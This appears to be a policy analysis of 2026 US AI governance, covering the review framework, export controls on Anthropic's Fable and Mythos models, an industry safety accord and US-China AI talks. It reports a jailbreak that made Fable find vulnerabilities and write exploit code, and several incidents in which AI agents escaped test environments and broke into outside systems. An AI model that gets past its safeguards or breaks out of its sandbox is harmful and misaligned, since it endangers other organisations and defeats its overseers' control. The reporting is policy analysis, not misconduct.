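The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* found that the launch used a lot of wartime language but explained little about how Gold Eagle works. Jam Kraprayoon, a colleague of Bearman's, objects that a powerful model alone will not make a hospital with a tiny security team safer, because the hospital also needs tools that fit its systems and people to install them.

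Three days after the launch, CNBC reported, citing one unnamed person, that the White House would also use the clearinghouse to approve which companies could have access to new models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of its equivalent, Daybreak. A source now expected such programmes to need explicit government approval for each partner. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reprints the report, also includes the White House's denial. An official said that the government does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

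The order lets the government help choose partners, but only within a framework that developers join voluntarily. It gives the clearinghouse no role in choosing them.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time and would not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

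The next day officials showed the final text to a group of companies but did not let them photograph or scan it. Fortune (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement. Companies have since had to rely largely on their memory of the text. According to Semafor, officials also told companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

Outsiders know about the framework from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites them as saying that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, with no clear definition of either. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict their own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies would take part. The officials asked for models close to their finished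 form, which makes sense because testing an early version may miss abilities that appear later in training.

One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean", according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). That may be enough for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which talk to the White House constantly, but it is little help to a smaller company that was not part of the discussions and does not know whether its next model qualifies. Groups on both the left and right have called for the framework to be published, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). By mid-October the White House had still not published it, and Conner, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), was asking whether it allowed companies to share their models with allied governments.

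The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is backwards for security, because a company can withdraw a closed model or block a dangerous user, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have copied. An American open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos would need the review more than Mythos did. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, because American open models compete with Chinese ones that no White House framework can cover.

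It also focuses on models that a company is about to release. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warned in June that companies use their most capable models internally first, often for months, and may never release some of them. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The framework, which the White House completed a few weeks later, has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

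### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 officials reportedly went beyond overseeing model releases and asked companies to stop a line of research. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, for instance, but today's computers would need far longer than the age of the universe to recover them from the product. That is true only until someone finds a shortcut, and AI models have become good at looking for mathematical shortcuts.

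In July Anthropic published two results that researchers obtained with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to withstand future quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for stored and transmitted data. AES scrambles data in 10 or more rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) stresses that neither result affects systems now in use.

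The companies' unpublished findings worried the government more. *The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that Google had also reported fast progress, though to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

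On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Neither company announced a pause. Three days later the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The agency could truthfully say this and still have asked for a pause in one narrow field.

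The NSA faced a similar question in 1981, when a panel of American academics and agency representatives recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send it their papers before publishing them. The agency has a conflict of interest in such matters because it protects American communications but also breaks foreign codes, which is easier when weaknesses stay secret. This time it did warn the public, urging organisations in early December to move to the newer standards, sooner than the companies had expected.

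A pause would keep Chinese spies from getting the findings, but Chinese mathematicians with a good model of their own could still make the same discoveries. If Chinese developers are less than a year behind, a pause is worthwhile mainly if banks, browser makers and governments use the time to replace their encryption.

### Is the system voluntary?

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, made the narrowest objection on the day Trump signed the order. The NSA uses a secret benchmark, which the developer cannot contest, to decide whether a model is covered. Koopman wrote that developers can decline to join the program but cannot refuse to have a model labeled as covered.

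Koopman is right about models already on the market, which the NSA can test like any other customer. But before release, the agency can hardly run its benchmark on a model that the developer has not provided. The order attaches no duties to the label. The label would harm developers if customers, insurers or export officials treated it as a warning, and developers have no formal way to appeal it.

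Adam Conner makes a broader case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. He argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. Officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, all without a statute. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI gave way two weeks later. Conner worries that a president could abuse this power by giving his own party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other party, or by holding up a model while a rival company in which his family had invested released its own. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, though secret rules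 would make such evidence hard to find.

People on the right share much of this analysis. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also treats the order as a disguised licensing regime. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result looked more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

The White House is correct in the strict legal sense, because a developer that ignored a request under the order would break no rule, whereas releasing a product without a required licence is illegal. But the government can then use some other power against the developer, as Anthropic found. The developer might win in court a year later, but its model would be obsolete by then. OpenAI limited sales of a finished product to 20 companies without a legal order. It may simply have valued the administration's goodwill,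 but a company that has to delay its main product to get that goodwill is not making a free choice in any sense that matters to its customers.

VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and likens the process to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models, and his claim contradicts what the White House told CNBC in July. If he is right, the review works as a licensing requirement, though it is not one in law.

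Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, compares government testing under Executive Order 14409 with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish their criteria and courts can review their decisions. The testing lacks these protections, and the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives Congress's auditors no role. Hickok concedes that publishing the benchmark could show an adversary which attacks the government can detect, but this does not justify hiding the rest. She also notes that within days of the order, the administration told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models. Conner would let the government hold back a dangerous model temporarily, under a law that required disclosure and allowed companies to go to court.

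### What review costs and gains against China

In May, Trump feared that reviews would reduce the American lead. If the lead is six to nine months, as Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimates, delaying every model by 90 days would use up a third to a half of it, so Trump's objection to the first draft was reasonable. A 30-day delay would use up a ninth to a sixth.

GPT-5.6 lost less than that. OpenAI had shown the model to the government while still preparing it, and the go-ahead came by 8 July, at most 12 days after the planned open launch on 26 June. That extra wait was at most 4% to 7% of the lead. Even these figures overstate the damage to American research, because a developer can use its own model and train the next one while officials test. The developer does lose revenue and feedback from users. Chinese companies that distil American models also have to wait for the release.

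The risk is greater in foreign markets. At the end of June, most foreign customers could buy neither OpenAI's newest model nor Anthropic's. In mid-July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely caught up with both. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," arguing that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, had warned in June that limits on the release and export of American models could let Chinese rivals win the competition for foreign sales.

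The framework can do nothing about K3 directly. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in Biden's White House, thought its treatment of open models might even help Chinese developers. That help seems unlikely to matter much while the review lasts only weeks. Customers who choose a Chinese open model usually want a cheap model they can run and modify themselves, and would not have waited for GPT-5.6 anyway.

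Despite these drawbacks, review gives defenders time to fix flaws. They have as long as the American lead in hacking ability lasts, because after that anyone can download an equally skilled model. If K3 is as good at hacking as it is at other things, the members of Project Glasswing had little more than three months from the announcement of Mythos Preview. A Chinese intelligence agency or a criminal with an open model cannot use any flaw they patched in that time. The benefit therefore depends on how fast organisations install patches, and Gold Eagle has published nothing to show whether they now do so faster.

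Testing also gives the government advance knowledge of new models. Before Mythos, it had to rely mostly on companies' own accounts and CAISI's voluntary tests. Bearman doubts that government testers can keep up by themselves and wants qualified outsiders to have access too. The outside auditors promised in a later accord may partly meet that need.

Delay is probably less of a problem than secrecy, because a company can plan around a fixed 30 days, but neither it nor its customers abroad can plan around a standard they have not seen. Hickok expects few foreign businesses to depend heavily on models that Washington can have "unplugged overnight", and few foreign governments to trust the NSA's judgement of which models are safe. Publishing the framework would ease some of that worry without revealing anything about the benchmark.

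## The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models

Under Executive Order 14409, developers choose whether to show a new model to the government before release. Anthropic gave officials a preview of its next model and worked with them to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The company released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using it without a licence, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide.

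### From release to withdrawal

The model came in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work, as Mythos Preview had in April. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would probably still find nothing dangerous.

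Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They had Fable point out several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the government acted after a 24-hour scramble.

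Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. He told the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explain what the danger was. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute that evening. Fable last responded at 9:57 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived, so Anthropic either received an extension or missed the deadline.

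Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. Three days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether unrestricted models had the same capability and who would decide when access could return. Rep. Liccardo's office published the questions in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

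On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and the permission also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other Glasswing partners.

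### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order left American citizens free to use both models. But US export law also covers some transfers within the United States. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, the release counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, which includes students and engineers on temporary visas.

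Blocking users abroad would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and one business account may serve employees from many countries. Facing possible criminal penalties, it switched off both models for everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It did give American customers a reason to complain, but Anthropic could hardly have built a system for checking nationality in one evening.

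The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls on staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that certain transactions now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a public rule. BIS has regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

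He cited two powers. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking ability gave officials a factual basis to worry about foreign military intelligence. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using these powers to restrict every foreigner in the world.

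It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A user sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but the model's parameters stay on the servers. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS had none. The AI Diffusion Rule had put the parameters of powerful models under export control, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and BIS was not enforcing it.

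Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply from Commerce, that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the technology. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make access to Fable one.

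Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal case plausible. Export rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and attack code written by a model might qualify. That would support a control on dangerous answers better than a control on every use of the model, unless Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

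On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

### The administration's account and Anthropic's

On 14 June a senior administration official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing the vulnerabilities and said this had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that another official told Politico the controls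 were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that night, said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a codebase and fix any flaws, and the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed found only a few minor flaws that were already known. The company later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. All eight other models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making a similar point.

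Anthropic has the better technical argument. Officials have published no evidence against its tests, and Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the tests show only that what Amazon found was harmless. They cannot rule out that someone could have pushed the same technique further, and officials who had known about it for a day might reasonably have worried about that. That worry would justify asking Anthropic to act quickly, and the company did not answer the charge that it refused in either of its public statements. The worry less clearly justifies 18 days of controls.

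Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said there had been no interagency review, because an "is informed" letter does not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Some observers suspected retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, but neither proves retaliation.

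Anthropic had also helped to create the alarm. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if "you describe your product as a munition in every press release," a government will eventually believe you (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessments and with protection against arbitrary decisions.

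Jacob Helberg, the architect of the US-led technology supply chain alliance Pax Silica, defended the controls in July as brief curbs meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable offered attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, which would weaken that defence. The order also took Mythos 5 away for at least two weeks from organisations that were using it to protect infrastructure, though they could presumably fall back on the older preview.

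### The terms of return

Lutnick said that in return for the government lifting the controls, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic said it had also promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. The company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work.

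Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter gives no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Lutnick also wrote on social media that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Four weeks earlier, Trump had said that new models did not need government approval.

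### Export law as a brake on American developers

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from rivals, to recall an American product. It was being lenient with Chinese buyers at the time. It had approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and BIS had added no one to its Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called it "cartoonish" that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar the British from America's best models.

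At the July hearing, Kessler warned that BIS could also restrict other developers' models if those developers did not follow the process set out in Trump's executive order, S&P Global reported. But Anthropic had shown its model to the government before release, which was about all of that process that existed in early June. Other developers cannot tell from the case what they should do differently to avoid the same treatment, except perhaps withdraw a model as soon as officials ask.

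*Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called export controls an appropriate way to keep AI labs in line and cited past limits on encryption as a precedent. He said Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. Officials had described the measure in June as a last resort, but it had become a standing threat against companies that do not cooperate.

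The 1990s limits on encryption largely failed to stop its spread, which makes them an awkward precedent. The threat also does not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Rasser's steps between doing nothing and a shutdown

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, proposes that Congress create an independent agency to check claims about dangerous models and choose a remedy to match. CAISI would be the agency's technical core.

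| What the agency finds | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help for misuse | Conditions on use, narrower access, more logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions and required fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | Emergency order and classified review |

In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim before imposing a temporary order, and 30 days to justify the order in writing. Orders would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and companies could go to court. Rasser thinks 72 hours would be enough because the agency would already have test results from a 30-day review before release. His plan therefore depends on the kind of compulsory review that Trump ruled out. He argues that much of the review would run alongside the developer's own testing, and that a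 company can plan for a scheduled delay but not for a sudden shutdown.

If Anthropic's account is right, the June jailbreak called for a patch and monitoring, which is much of what the government got after 18 days. Sacks's account would instead justify an emergency order. The outcome would depend on who did the checking, and CAISI has only about 30 staff. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year.

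The Atlantic Council's commentary proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government produces new evidence. That limit would not have affected the June controls, because Lutnick lifted them within 30 days. Rasser's 72-hour check would have mattered more. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) suggests a simpler approach from software security, in which officials would tell the developer about a jailbreak in confidence and set a deadline for patching it. This might have settled the June case in days if Anthropic had cooperated, but the government still needs a stronger remedy for a company that refuses.

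### What it did to the American position abroad

Rasser argues that sudden cut-offs push foreign customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good, but he gives no usage figures. The immediate effect was probably small, because customers who lost Fable for 18 days could still use Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Moonshot released Kimi K3 two weeks after Fable returned, and any customers it won may have chosen it because they liked the model or its price rather than because of the cut-off.

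The damage to trust may last longer. A week before the shutdown, Trump had signed NSPM-11, under which no company should be able to cut American forces off from AI they depend on. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, observes that the government then made Anthropic cut off allied governments in the same way. An ally that wants the same protection needs a copy of a model on machines it controls. Chinese developers of open-weight models offer such copies to anyone, while Anthropic keeps its best models on servers that it or its American partners run.

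Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China. His prediction is so far unconfirmed, but even a few departures could matter more than 18 days of lost sales.

Despite these drawbacks, the government got better safeguards on Fable and a promise of earlier access to Anthropic's models. It gained little advantage over China, since Kimi K2.7 could already do what had worried officials.

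Foreign customers can also protect themselves without leaving American suppliers. Spencer Fane advises companies to consider requiring their AI vendors to prove that they can switch to another model if a government withdraws the one they use. A vendor with that ability can also switch to a Chinese model.

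## The 2026 accord with AI companies, its task force and the talks with China

The June export controls gave the Commerce Department a way to stop a model, but the government still had not said publicly what it expected of developers. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a short statement of those expectations, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, at a lunch with Trump. Four days earlier, his government had announced talks with China on AI. The accord and the talks are connected because many people who want American developers to slow down think that slowing down is safe only if Chinese developers do the same.

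### What the companies promised

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. They promised four layers of control over frontier models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they set for each layer in December.

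| Layer | What the companies promised | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems found | Form the team by 31 December |
| Outside auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
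| Board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January |

The controls must cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and must keep models from breaking into computer systems on their own. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

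Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible laws later. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but called it only "a start".

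A public promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long punished companies for breaking their own privacy policies, on the theory that a false promise deceives customers. It could bring a similar case against a company that advertised an audit it never had. But the accord's wording is so general that a company would have to ignore it almost completely to lose such a case.

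The December dates make the promises easier to check, but the companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to apply, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Financial auditors work from published accounting rules, and since 2002 a separate board has inspected the auditors of listed companies. AI auditors have neither, and the companies they audit will choose and pay them.

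The board committee may matter most, though its deadline is the least firm. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A better internal team would not have helped if the executives had ignored it too, but independent directors can overrule executives.

### A new name for AI

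Trump also signed Executive Order 14434 that day, telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order does not change existing laws, regulations or contracts, and that SI covers everything in the current legal definition of AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. That put the deadline at 28 November.

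Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that is better than the best humans at nearly everything. The order makes it harder for officials to discuss that possibility, since they now need another word for it. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

### The Super Intelligence Force

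On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named two heads: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC. In later accounts Clayton chairs it alone and Ferguson is a vice chair, along with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office.

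The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day deadline, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so the task force must report by 12 February 2027 on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technology with civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". Trump appointed Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang to that council in March 2026. Two of the people who shaped the accord will therefore advise the government on whether it is enough, unless they stand aside.

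*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the rest of the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system through which developers would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

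Developers have reason to be wary of Michael's system, since the June controls began with Amazon's report of a jailbreak, and Michael has defended such controls as a way to keep AI companies in line. A company that expects such treatment will hesitate to report a problem that outsiders might never notice. Aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA database can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Michael's system would probably need a similar protection before companies would report anything worse than what they already disclose.

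Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, expects the task force to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he notes that Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees one such organisation for stockbrokers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Nguyen warns that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and judge themselves by that definition. He would add members from banking, health care and public-interest groups, include a national laboratory to represent security agencies, and give allies such as Britain a forum.

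These changes would help, but the brokers' regulator works mainly because the law backs it. Most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and the commission must approve most of its rules. An AI developer could leave Nguyen's organisation and carry on as before. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign.

### What is left for the NSC

The NSC has no visible part in the accord, the task force or the talks with China. The task force now does what an NSC committee would once have done. Ruberry lists the vice president, the defence and treasury secretaries and David Sacks among its members, but not the national security adviser, Marco Rubio. That list may be incomplete, and Rubio could presumably join a meeting if he wanted to.

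Giving this job to the director of national intelligence could bias intelligence assessments. American intelligence chiefs traditionally stay out of policy because an official who has chosen a policy will be tempted to see evidence that supports it. Clayton oversees the agencies that assess China's progress in AI, and he also leads the group that decides how tightly to supervise China's American competitors. An NSC committee would keep those two jobs separate.

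The NSC's role in talks with Beijing has also shrunk. Tarun Chhabra, then the NSC's senior director for technology and now at Anthropic, helped lead the American delegation at the two governments' first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. But in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters what Trump and Xi had agreed about military AI.

### The September dialogue and incident channel

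Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published separate lists of results rather than a joint text on AI. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with AI as the seventh item.

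*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese government passages on AI, which are nearly identical. The two countries will hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by" November, while the Chinese government wrote "in" November. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The two terms currently cover the same systems, though this could change if Congress adopts a new definition.

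Neither passage defines an incident or sets out who must report one, how quickly, or who will answer. The memorandum that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1963 to set up their hotline had an annex specifying the telegraph circuit and the cities it would run through.

A working channel would be useful. In July, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and Nguyen writes that OpenAI's incidents affected institutions around the world. If such an agent got into a Chinese power company, engineers there might reasonably take it for an American attack. Washington could call to explain what had happened and help the engineers shut the agent out, but the Chinese side would have to answer the call and believe the explanation. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

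### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had made much the same point in Washington, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes.

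Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

The meeting therefore produced less in writing than Joe Biden's last one with Xi, in Lima in November 2024, when both governments recorded that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, so the lack of a written text matters more. If "involved" means that a commander approves the use of a weapon in advance, the agreement changes little, but if it means that a person must approve each target, it would rule out weapons that the Pentagon's directive allows.

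| Subject | What each side said | In writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Both: talks on risks and benefits | Yes, in two parallel texts |
| Incident channel | Both: agreed to set one up | Yes, but without details |
| Guardrails | Trump: some are needed | No details published |
| Human control of AI | China: always | In the Chinese account |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent: always | No |

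Nothing in this table limits how fast either country may develop AI.

### Why slowing down depends on China

The break-ins of 2026 suggest that developers' ability to control their models has not kept up with the models' capabilities. The gap could widen quickly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next, better AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control if that process were "fully unconstrained", Giella reports. More time between generations of models would allow more work on safety. But a company that slows down alone mainly loses customers to competitors, and a country that does so may face the same problem on a larger scale.

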